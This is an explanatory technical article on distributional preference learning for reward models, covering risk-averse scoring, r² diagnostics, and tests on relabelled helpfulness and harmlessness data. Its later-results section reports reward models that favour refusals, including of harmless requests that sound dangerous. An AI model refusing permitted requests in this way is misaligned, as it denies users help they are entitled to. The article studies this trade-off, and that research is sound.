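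In the mean-and-variance model, the arbitrary scale of utility does not change r², because rescaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. However, r² depends on the set of responses. If the utility of each response has a standard deviation of 1, and the mean utilities have a standard deviation of 2 across responses, r² is 4/5 = 0.8. If the responses are more alike and their means have a standard deviation of only 0.5, r² is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though people's utilities for each response vary just as much. r² can be compared fairly between two datasets only if their responses vary similarly in quality. The r² values from the two versions of DPL are not comparable, because the categorical version's r² depends on the spacing of its utility values.

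For a single response, the corresponding measure is its variance. The missing information probably matters most for responses with much larger variance than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read these responses and work out what might divide people before deploying a model.

### A test with a hidden coin toss

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on the simulated responses they had used to check the Borda count theorem. In that simulation, a hidden coin toss makes any response numbered 0.8 or higher worth either twice its number or nothing, and everyone agrees about the rest. DPL gave much wider distributions to the responses whose value depends on the coin toss than to the others.

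The labels give clear evidence of this spread, because a response above 0.8 wins half of its comparisons with each response below 0.8, whether the other response's number is 0.1 or 0.7. A response with a narrow distribution would instead nearly always beat responses far below its mean.

If the model recovered the true distributions exactly, r² would be 0.083/(0.083 + 0.163) = 0.34. Here 0.083, or 1/12, is the variance of the mean utilities, since each response's mean utility equals its number, and 0.163 is the average variance from the coin toss. But the labels do not determine these variances. If the winning side of the coin made a response worth 100 times its number instead of twice, no comparison's outcome would change. The experiment shows that DPL can locate the responses that hidden context affects, which is easier than measuring how much the context changes their utility.

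### Scoring responses by a low quantile

A developer can also use the distributions to choose between responses. Risk-averse scoring ranks each response by a low quantile of its utility distribution, and Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 0.01 quantile, the level that a response's utility falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is

$$q_{0.01}(a) = \mu(a) - 2.326\,\sigma(a),$$

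so each additional unit of standard deviation cancels about 2.33 units of mean utility.

In the example with means of 1 and 0.5, the 0.01 quantile is 1 − 2.326 × 2, or about −3.65, for response a and 0.5 − 2.326 × 0.5, or about −0.66, for response b. Risk-averse scoring therefore picks b, although a has the higher mean and the model predicts that 60% of annotators prefer it. Scoring by any quantile below about 0.37 would give the same result.

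For the categorical model, a developer adds up the probabilities, starting from the lowest value, until the total reaches 0.01. With only ten values, many responses would tie unless the developer interpolates between values.

The low quantile can replace the usual reward in RLHF, so that the chatbot learns to avoid responses that the model predicts some people would rate very badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this as a defence against prompts that exploit the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The method makes sense only if the model estimates a wide spread for the responses people actually disagree about. Even then, it may not be fair to everyone.

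### One annotator judges both responses

Both versions of DPL draw the utilities of a and b independently. But in the data, the same annotator judges both responses, and the formal definition of hidden context uses the same z for both, so the two utilities can be strongly correlated.

Suppose z has a standard normal distribution, with u(b, z) = z and u(a, z) = z + 0.1. Everyone prefers a by exactly 0.1, so a wins every labelled comparison. Taken separately, the utilities of a and b have means of 0.1 and 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the two utilities are drawn independently from these true distributions, a wins with probability Φ(0.1/√2), which is only about 0.53.

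The published loss implies that training would move the model away from the true distributions. If the gap between the means stayed at 0.1, both standard deviations would have to shrink from 1 to about 0.03 for the model to predict 99%. More labels would not correct this, because the true distributions fit the labels badly.

The general formula for the variance of the utility difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[u(a,z) - u(b,z)\big] = \sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b),$$

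where ρ is the correlation between the two utilities. DPL leaves out the last term. With a positive correlation, it needs standard deviations that are too small to match the labels. With a negative one, for instance when people who like a tend to dislike b, it needs standard deviations that are too large.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that an annotator's judgments of two responses are not always independent, since the same person tends to rate similar responses alike. They include a term for this correlation when they train their mean-and-variance model. Thurstone's original 1927 model already allowed for correlated utilities, according to Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012).

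The coin-toss experiment hardly tests this assumption, because only 4% of randomly drawn pairs have both responses above 0.8. In all other pairs, at least one response has the same utility for everyone, so the two utilities are uncorrelated. When both responses are above 0.8, the same toss decides both utilities. If the toss is favourable, the higher number wins. Otherwise, both utilities are zero and the labels split evenly. The higher number therefore wins 75% of the time, whereas independent tosses would give 62.5%.

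### What the fitted variance can mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when DPL estimates the distribution of utilities accurately. There is one kind of correlation that does no harm to its comparisons. Suppose a person's utility for a response is

$$u(a, z) = \mu(a) + c(z) + e(a, z),$$

where c(z) is the same for every response and the e terms are independent and normal. Some annotators might be generous to all responses and others harsh. Since c(z) cancels when a person compares two responses, DPL's formula is correct if σ(a)² stands for the variance of e(a, z) alone. The fitted variance then measures how much people differ over this response in particular, up to the arbitrary scale. In the example where everyone prefers a by 0.1, this variance is zero, which correctly reflects that nobody disagrees about the order.

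People's tastes usually affect some responses and not others. For example, people might judge two long answers and one short one. Everyone gives the short answer a utility of 0.4. The long answers have mean utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and each person's taste for length raises or lowers both by the same amount. This taste follows a standard normal distribution across people.

| | Long answer 1 | Long answer 2 | Short answer |
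|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| True standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation in the DPL fit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True 0.01 quantile | −1.73 | −1.83 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 quantile in the DPL fit | 0.60 | 0.50 | −1.93 |

Everyone prefers the first long answer to the second, and the mean-and-variance model can match this only if the standard deviations of both approach zero. The long answers beat the short one in only 58% and 54% of comparisons, so the model has to assign all the spread to the short answer. The fit reproduces every preference share, but risk-averse scoring then ranks the short answer last, although it ranks first by the true quantiles.

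No other method could settle the matter from these people's choices. If we subtract each person's liking for length from their utilities for all three answers, the long answers have the same utility for everyone and the short answer varies, but each person's ranking stays the same. Cattelan gives a similar example with three options. In one version, the utilities are independent and each has a variance of 1. In the other, some utilities are correlated and the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25. The difference in utility between any two options has a variance of 2 in both versions, so the choices have the same probabilities.

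In the Pell Grant example, the result of risk-averse scoring depends on which option we use as the baseline. Suppose that leaving out the grant information has a utility of 0 for everyone, and that including it has a utility of −1 for the well-off students and 10 for the poorer ones. The 0.01 quantile is −1 for including the information and 0 for leaving it out, so risk-averse scoring leaves it out. We could equally say that including it has a utility of 0 for everyone, and that leaving it out has a utility of 1 for the well-off students and −10 for the poorer ones. The quantiles are then 0 for including the information and −10 for leaving it out, so risk-averse scoring includes it. The two descriptions differ only in the baseline, and each student's preference and its strength are the same in both.

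In the DPL fit, the baseline depends on which responses the developer compares. With two short answers and one long one, the model would assign the spread to the long answer. With two short and two long answers, the fit would have to be a compromise, because no set of independent normal distributions could match all the shares. Agreement within each kind would require every standard deviation to approach zero, but disagreement between long and short answers would require some spread.

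Having the model estimate the correlations as well would not avoid the problem, because pairwise labels are not enough to determine them. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for jointly normal utilities, with the baseline and scale fixed by convention. For three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means, variances and correlations predict the same pairwise shares. For example, if all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. Under the same conventions, observing which of three options people like best does determine the means, variances and correlations.

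Cherapanamjeri and colleagues compared a model trained on pairwise choices with one trained on choices among three options. Each model predicted a simulated person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. In one setting with equal means and strong correlations, the pairwise model had a median accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, while the three-option model reached 79%. When the means differed and the correlations had the same structure, both models reached 95%, so pairwise training does not always fail at prediction. However, the pairwise model's fitted correlations were unreliable, and some were nonzero even in simulations without any correlation.

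Separate distributions also do not show whether the same people are dissatisfied each time. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, raise this objection for tasks with several steps. Suppose half the people value steps A and C at 1 and step B at 0, while the other half value B at 1 and A and C at 0. DPL would give each step the same distribution, an even chance of 0 or 1. But A followed by B gives everyone a total of 1, whereas A followed by C gives half the people 2 and the other half 0.

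DPL estimates each response's distribution from pairwise labels, which compare responses with one another, so the correlations it leaves out can change which response appears risky. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do not consider this omission a problem for language models that give a single response, because the risk of a response then depends only on its own distribution. That is true once the distribution is known, but DPL has to estimate it from those comparisons.

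## The test on conflicting helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues collected in 2022. The dataset records which criterion each label followed, so the researchers could withhold the criterion from the reward models and check whether DPL detected that something was missing. The reward models were based on Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023, so the results describe reward models of that generation.

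### Why half of the labels came from GPT-3.5

For the helpfulness labels, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness labels, they tried to provoke the chatbot and chose the more harmful response, so the other response counts as preferred in the data. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so the harmlessness conversations tended to get worse.

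A reward model can therefore often infer the criterion from the text, even though the input doesn't state it. Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained on the original labels and found that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to harmless prompts by helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had similarly found that their models trained on both favoured helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

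To hide the criterion properly, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. They based the instructions on those that Bai and colleagues had given to crowdworkers, and asked GPT-3.5 to explain its reasoning before choosing. An ordinary question could now have a harmlessness label, and a dangerous request could have a helpfulness label. The relabeling also balanced the dataset, since Bai and colleagues counted about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and swapping the criterion on a random half would give about 81,000 of each.

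When GPT-3.5 judged by the same criterion as the original label, it agreed with the human choice 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers. We would expect this rate if the human and GPT-3.5 each picked the better response about 75% of the time and made independent errors. The relabelled data therefore probably contain a lot of noise as well as conflict. GPT-3.5 also supplied every helpfulness label on the provocative prompts, so some of the conflict may reflect differences between GPT-3.5 and people rather than between helpfulness and harmlessness.

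### Which responses the reward models preferred

The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt collected responses to such prompts from ChatGPT and Claude in 2023. Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the 187 pairs in which one chatbot gave a harmful response and the other a safe one. They counted how often each reward model gave the harmful response the higher score. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of pairs in HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set on which the model gave the higher score to the response the human annotator preferred.

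| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
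| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness model preferred the harmful response in only 7 of the 187 pairs, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in 47 pairs (25.1%). Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training a single reward model on two competing criteria is one cause of jailbreaks. The result makes this plausible, but they strengthened the conflict by relabelling and report no figures for models trained on the original labels. The 25.1% therefore does not show how much mixed criteria contribute to jailbreaks in ordinary training.

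DPL helped only with risk-averse scoring. When the researchers scored each response by its mean, both DPL models did worse than the standard model, scoring the harmful response higher in 57 and 60 pairs. Scoring by the 0.01 quantile reduced these numbers to 38 and 25.

With 187 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 3 points. If we treat the results as independent samples, the gap between the standard model and the risk-averse categorical model is nearly three standard errors. The gap between the standard model and the risk-averse mean-and-variance model is nine pairs, or about one standard error, so chance could explain it. Both risk-averse models were about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model.

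Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a prompt asking for help with vandalism. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal, but also a larger standard deviation, which put its 0.01 quantile below the refusal's.

It is less clear why harmful answers should have the wider distribution. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request has a utility of 1 by helpfulness and 0 by harmlessness, and a refusal has the reverse. Each then has an even chance of 0 or 1, so risk-averse scoring can favour the refusal only if the model has learned some asymmetry. For instance, dangerous answers may rank at the very bottom by harmlessness, while polite refusals rank nearer the middle by helpfulness. DPL's spread for a response also depends on the other responses in the data, as with the long and short answers earlier, so a different mix could make refusals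 look risky instead.

The test also gives little evidence of how a chatbot would behave, because the researchers did not train one on any of these rewards. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, and it might find harmful ones to which the reward model wrongly assigns a narrow distribution. Testing on a fixed set of 187 pairs cannot rule this out. Each pair also compares a response from ChatGPT with one from Claude, so differences in style between the two may have affected the scores.

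### Detecting the mixture with r²

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained DPL models on each kind of label separately and compared their r² values, the estimated share of the variation in utility that the text explains.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions had their lowest r² on the mixed labels, as expected if DPL detects the hidden criterion. Hadfield-Menell described this kind of detection as the method's main use. The random relabelling makes the comparison fairer because both criteria are applied to a similar range of prompts and responses.

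A simple case shows what size of fall to expect. Suppose each response has one utility for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, both with a variance of 1 across responses, and the labels use each criterion half the time. If ρ is the correlation between the two utilities, the response's mean utility has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2 across responses, and the average variance within a response is (1 − ρ)/2. These add up to 1, so

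$$r^2 = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

Without any other noise, r² would be 1 if the criteria always agreed, 0.5 if they were unrelated and 0 if they were exact opposites. The mean-and-variance model's r² of 0.53 is therefore closer to the value for unrelated criteria than to the value for opposite ones, although label noise and DPL's independence assumption also affect it.

The two versions of DPL gave very different r² values on the same labels, so a developer cannot tell from a single r² whether a new dataset mixes two criteria. The developer would need to compare it with the r² from a similar dataset labeled by one criterion, which is unlikely to exist if nobody recorded the criteria.

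*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the helpfulness and harmlessness data, found quality problems and a failure to define clearly what harmlessness means. Crowdworkers interpreted the word in different ways, which may partly explain why r² was lower for harmlessness than for helpfulness.

### Later results on the same data

No one appears to have independently replicated the relabelled experiment. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the test for their method, Pareto optimal preference learning (POPL), which produces a set of reward functions instead of one. POPL puts the preference labels in random order and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the candidate functions that agree with each label. If no remaining candidate agrees with a label, all of them stay. Repeating this with new random orders favours functions that satisfy different combinations of labels.

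With the average score across the set, POPL preferred the harmful response in 17.6% of pairs and had a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. With the 10th percentile of the scores, the figures were 15.0% and 65.7%. At 15.0%, POPL preferred the harmful response in only three more pairs than the risk-averse categorical model did. The published figures for the standard and DPL models are identical to the original ones. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues probably reused them, so the agreement does not confirm the first experiment.

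Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) ran a larger study with the original labels, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 standard reward models on HH-RLHF, using six base models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, three kinds of training data and three random seeds. The table shows how often the models scored the desired response higher on three of the study's tests, averaged over the base models.

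| Desired response | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuse an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Answer a harmless request that sounds dangerous | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The last row shows a drawback that the jailbreak test does not measure directly. A reward model can score well on harmful prompts by favouring refusals everywhere, including where a refusal is the wrong response.

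The mixed models did poorly on dangerous requests even though the original prompts reveal the labeling criterion. The models' small size may be part of the reason. In the SmolLM2 family, mixed training lowered accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF data, compared with the average of the two single-criterion models, by about six points at 135 million parameters and about one point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models did not improve steadily with size in this way, but Bai and colleagues had also found that larger models performed better when trained on both criteria at once.

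Tanwar and Anatasova then looked for the conflict inside the networks. For each single-criterion model, they identified the neurons with the highest average activation on data for its own criterion. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. They also copied the activity of these neurons from each single-criterion model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tests, activity from the two models tended to change accuracy in opposite directions, but this pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tests.

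### Separate reward models for known criteria

A developer who knows which criterion each label followed can train one reward model per criterion and decide explicitly how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this option and present DPL for cases where nobody recorded the criterion, or where annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) recommends using a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones, instead of a single preference reward. If a developer could sort every prompt correctly, the two single-criterion models in the Llama-2 experiment would together give a harmful-response rate of 3.7% and a helpfulness accuracy of 72.6%. No model trained on the mixed labels came close to matching both figures. But sorting is hardest for jailbreaks, which often disguise a harmful request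 as a harmless one.

Scoring every response by both criteria avoids the need to sort prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this when training GPT-5. One reward model gives a response a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The final reward for prompts that raise safety issues is

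$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose a complete answer to a dangerous request has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal that suggests safe alternatives has h = 0.5 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.5. A severe violation always gets zero, however helpful it is, but the chatbot still earns more reward by being as helpful as safety allows.

In a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with this method and one to either comply or refuse. Outside reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The two models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, and neither used a single reward model fitted to mixed labels.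 The result supports the training method as a whole but does not show how much of the gain came from separating the rewards.

Other recent systems also keep the criteria separate. *GD$^2$PO* (2026) trains chatbots with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with preference labels for each criterion. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which is for models that process images as well as text, uses one reward model with separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its developers fit the outputs to numerical ratings and a combined score to preference pairs, so the system can learn how to weigh the criteria. All of these approaches need someone to name the criteria and collect labels or ratings for each, which a developer cannot do for a source of disagreement that nobody has noticed.

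## Later reward models that predict a distribution

DPL has to infer the spread of people's utilities from labels that record only which response each annotator preferred. Later researchers have used more informative labels or let the distributions take more complicated shapes. Some compared the predicted spread with the labels several people gave the same responses. Others measured only how often the model gave the better response the higher score, and a model can do well on that test even if its predicted spreads are meaningless.

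### Ties and strengths of preference

Zhang and colleagues, who studied disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also trained a mean-and-variance model on each dataset. DPL's loss depends only on which response won, while their loss also uses ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. They assume that an annotator's label depends on the utility of response a minus the utility of response b. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 produces a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference for a, and anything larger a significant preference for a. Differences below −0.5 produce preferences for b in the same way.

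If the difference has a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation s, the predicted share of ties is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5 - \Delta}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5 - \Delta}{s}\right),$$

and the shares of the other four labels follow in the same way. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the annotators' actual shares and the predicted ones.

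These labels help most when two responses have equal means, because DPL then predicts an even split whatever their standard deviations are. The new model's prediction changes with the spread. It predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference if s is 0.5, but that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will significantly prefer one response or the other if s is 2. The model can therefore distinguish a pair that leaves people indifferent from a pair that divides them, provided that annotators mean roughly the same thing by "slightly" and "significantly".

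DPL also treats an annotator's utilities for the two responses as independent. Zhang and colleagues include their correlation, ρ, when they compute s. They set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant η, for which they tried 0, 0.5 and 1 and kept the value that worked best on development data. With η = 1 and both standard deviations equal to 1, a pair that half the annotators call a tie has s = 1, compared with 1.41 if the utilities were independent.

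The new rule partly fixes the problem in the earlier example of the two long answers, where everyone preferred the first by 0.1. Everyone would call that pair a tie, so ρ would be 1 and the standard deviations would not have to shrink to zero. But if the first answer were better by 2, everyone would significantly prefer it and ρ would be 0, even though people's taste for length would affect both answers as before. The share of ties therefore measures correlation only when the two responses are about equally good.

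### How well the predicted spread finds contested pairs

To look for contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues compute

$$|\mu(a) - \mu(b)| - \lambda\,\big(\sigma(a) + \sigma(b)\big)$$

and treat low values as a sign of disagreement. They chose λ on 500 development pairs and tested on another 500 from each dataset. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model with DPL's loss. In the table, accuracy is agreement with individual annotators' preferences. Detection is the area under the ROC curve for finding pairs with significant preferences on both sides, and guessing would score 0.5.

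| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
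| Mean-and-variance, DPL's loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, KL loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The KL-trained model beat the DPL version on all four measures and was as accurate as the best Bradley–Terry model. But the large gap in accuracy may be due more to how the DPL baseline was trained than to DPL itself. The baseline's accuracy was 53.3%, barely better than guessing, whereas a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the MultiPref labels reached 64.8%. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance DPL model and a standard model on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the two were equally accurate on helpfulness.

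The gain in detection is less certain than it looks in the table. If contested pairs make up 11% of the MultiPref test set and 15% of the HelpSteer2 test set, as they do in the full datasets, each detection score has a standard error of about 0.04. The difference between 0.582 and 0.573 on HelpSteer2 could easily be chance. The difference between 0.615 and 0.549 on MultiPref is more promising, but still less than two standard errors. Zhang and colleagues also changed the labels, the loss and the treatment of correlation together, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped.

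The best detector of disagreement was a classifier that predicts how annotators' ratings of a response will be spread across the five-point scale. It learned from HelpSteer2's individual ratings, so it did not have to infer the spread from comparisons. It measures disagreement by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. The product is 0.25 if half the annotators give a 1 and half give a 5, and 0 if everyone gives the same rating. The classifier was slightly less accurate than the KL-trained model at predicting preferences.

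A detection score of 0.648 is useful for sorting pairs but too low to determine whether any single pair is contested. If 15% of pairs are contested, and the classifier's scores for contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width, then about 30% of the pairs it ranks in the most contested tenth would actually be contested.

Zhang and colleagues used the classifier this way on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' prompts. They ranked the prompts by how much the classifier predicted people would disagree about five leading models' answers, and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of these, a model asked for clarification, and its answer lost in five. Because they read only the highest-ranked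 prompts, these counts do not show how much rarer such disputes are in the rest of the benchmark.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Most preference datasets contain neither ratings nor strengths of preference. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) examine what a mean-and-variance model can learn without them. They point out that comparisons don't determine the zero point or scale of the fitted utilities, and argue that this makes the fitted variances hard to compare and interpret.

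This ambiguity does not affect DPL's two main uses, however. If we replace each μ by cμ + k and each σ by cσ, with c greater than zero, r² stays the same. A quantile μ + zσ, where z is −2.326 for the 0.01 quantile, becomes

$$(c\mu + k) + z\,c\sigma = c\,(\mu + z\sigma) + k,$$

so the order of responses by any quantile stays the same too.

The ambiguity matters more when a dataset has many prompts. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the labels allow a different k and c for each prompt. These choices don't affect rankings within a prompt, but they can change r² over the whole dataset. Suppose the means have a variance of 1 and the average variance within a response is also 1, so r² is 0.5. If the model added 10 to every mean for a random half of the prompts, r² would rise to 0.96, but the model would predict the same preferences. Similarly, different values of c could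 make one prompt appear more divisive than another. A network that shares its parameters across prompts may not learn such changes, but the labels do not rule them out. The cut-points of Zhang and colleagues do fix c, because doubling the means and standard deviations would change the predicted share of ties.

Small sets of responses cause a separate problem, since three responses give only three preference shares for four unknowns. Both of these fits predict that a beats b in 69% of comparisons, b beats c in 69%, and a beats c in 84%:

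| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 1: mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fit 1: standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fit 1: 0.01 quantile | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Fit 2: mean | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fit 2: standard deviation | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Fit 2: 0.01 quantile | −1.21 | −1.31 | −0.74 |

Risk-averse scoring picks *a* under the first fit and *c* under the second. No shift or change of scale turns one fit into the other, and more labels on these three pairs would not help a developer choose between the two fits.

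### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity with extra information about single responses. They fix two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ lower than τ₂, and call them anchors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response's utility reaches each threshold. For a normal distribution,

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \tau_k}{\sigma}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2.$$

Writing z_k for the value at which Φ equals q_k gives two linear equations, μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second from the first leaves τ₂ − τ₁ = σ(z₁ − z₂), so

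$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people put a response above the lower threshold and 31% put it above the upper one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5, so the standard deviation is 2/1.5 = 1.33 and the mean is 0.33. A single threshold would give only one equation for these two unknowns. With two thresholds, the mean and standard deviation can be found for each response separately, however few responses a prompt has.

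Fang and colleagues train their model on the sum of two losses. The first fits the usual normal formula to soft labels from comparisons. The second, weighted by 0.1 in their language-model experiments, fits the probabilities that a response falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. They prove that the errors in the estimated means and standard deviations shrink at the standard rate for this kind of regression, and that the smaller of the two datasets limits the rate.

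The comparison loss still assumes independence, so the two losses can conflict. For the two long answers, people's positions relative to the thresholds would imply standard deviations of 1, but their unanimous preference for the first answer would require standard deviations near zero.

In a simulation, the researchers drew each threshold label from the true distribution of utility. The model recovered the means and standard deviations, and it outperformed a model without thresholds even when 40% of the threshold labels were wrong.

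Real preference datasets usually have no threshold labels, so the researchers derived them from other models' scores. They used a published reward model from the Skywork series and two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4, which rated each response on six criteria, including factual correctness and clarity. They labeled responses in the bottom quarter of scores as below both thresholds and those in the top quarter as above both.

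The table shows results for reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The RewardBench and PPE Preference benchmarks measure how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher.

| Reward model | MultiPref training: RewardBench | MultiPref training: PPE | HelpSteer2 training: RewardBench | HelpSteer2 training: PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
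| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Mean-and-variance | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| With Skywork thresholds | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Pro thresholds | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

The mean-and-variance model without thresholds uses the same formula as DPL, and here it was at least as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models. This is further evidence that DPL's loss does not in itself cause the poor accuracy Zhang and colleagues found.

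Thresholds raised RewardBench accuracy by two to five points for models trained on MultiPref and made almost no difference for models trained on HelpSteer2. Smaller models gained more. The Skywork thresholds raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 48.1% to 67.0%.

Better identification is only one possible reason for these gains. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so training on its threshold labels transfers some of a stronger model's ability to the new model. The Bradley–Terry models were trained without such labels, so a fairer test would give a single-score model the same ones. Copying a stronger model cannot explain all of the gains, though, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores only 81.7% by itself, less than the 83.1% of the MultiPref model trained with its labels.

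Threshold labels taken from another model's scores also cannot measure how much people disagree. The proof treats each label as a draw from the population's utilities, so that q₁ and q₂ are shares of people. But Skywork gives each response a single score, which puts it in one of the three ranges with certainty. A flexible enough model could match all these labels by placing each mean in the right range and shrinking every standard deviation towards zero. Any spread the threshold labels produce reflects how hard Skywork's score is to predict from the text. The soft labels still contain information about disagreement, but Fang and colleagues discarded every pair on which the annotators split evenly.

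Their other tests also leave open whether a large standard deviation means that people disagree about a response. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and judged the picks with UltraRM-13b, a separate reward model. The models with thresholds did best, and scoring by a lower quantile improved the picks further. Since UltraRM-13b also gives each response a single score, this suggests only that the mean may be wrong when the standard deviation is large.

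A developer could get suitable thresholds by asking several annotators whether a response is acceptable and whether it is good. HelpSteer2's existing ratings could also be used, for instance by taking the share of annotators who rated a response at least 2 and the share who rated it at least 4.

### Responses that people either love or hate

Even correct thresholds would not help if the utilities are not normally distributed. Suppose half the people have a utility of 2 for a response and the other half −2, and the thresholds are again −1 and 1. Half the people are above each threshold, so z₁ and z₂ are both 0, and the formula for the standard deviation divides by zero. No normal distribution fits this case, because a normal distribution always puts some people between the thresholds.

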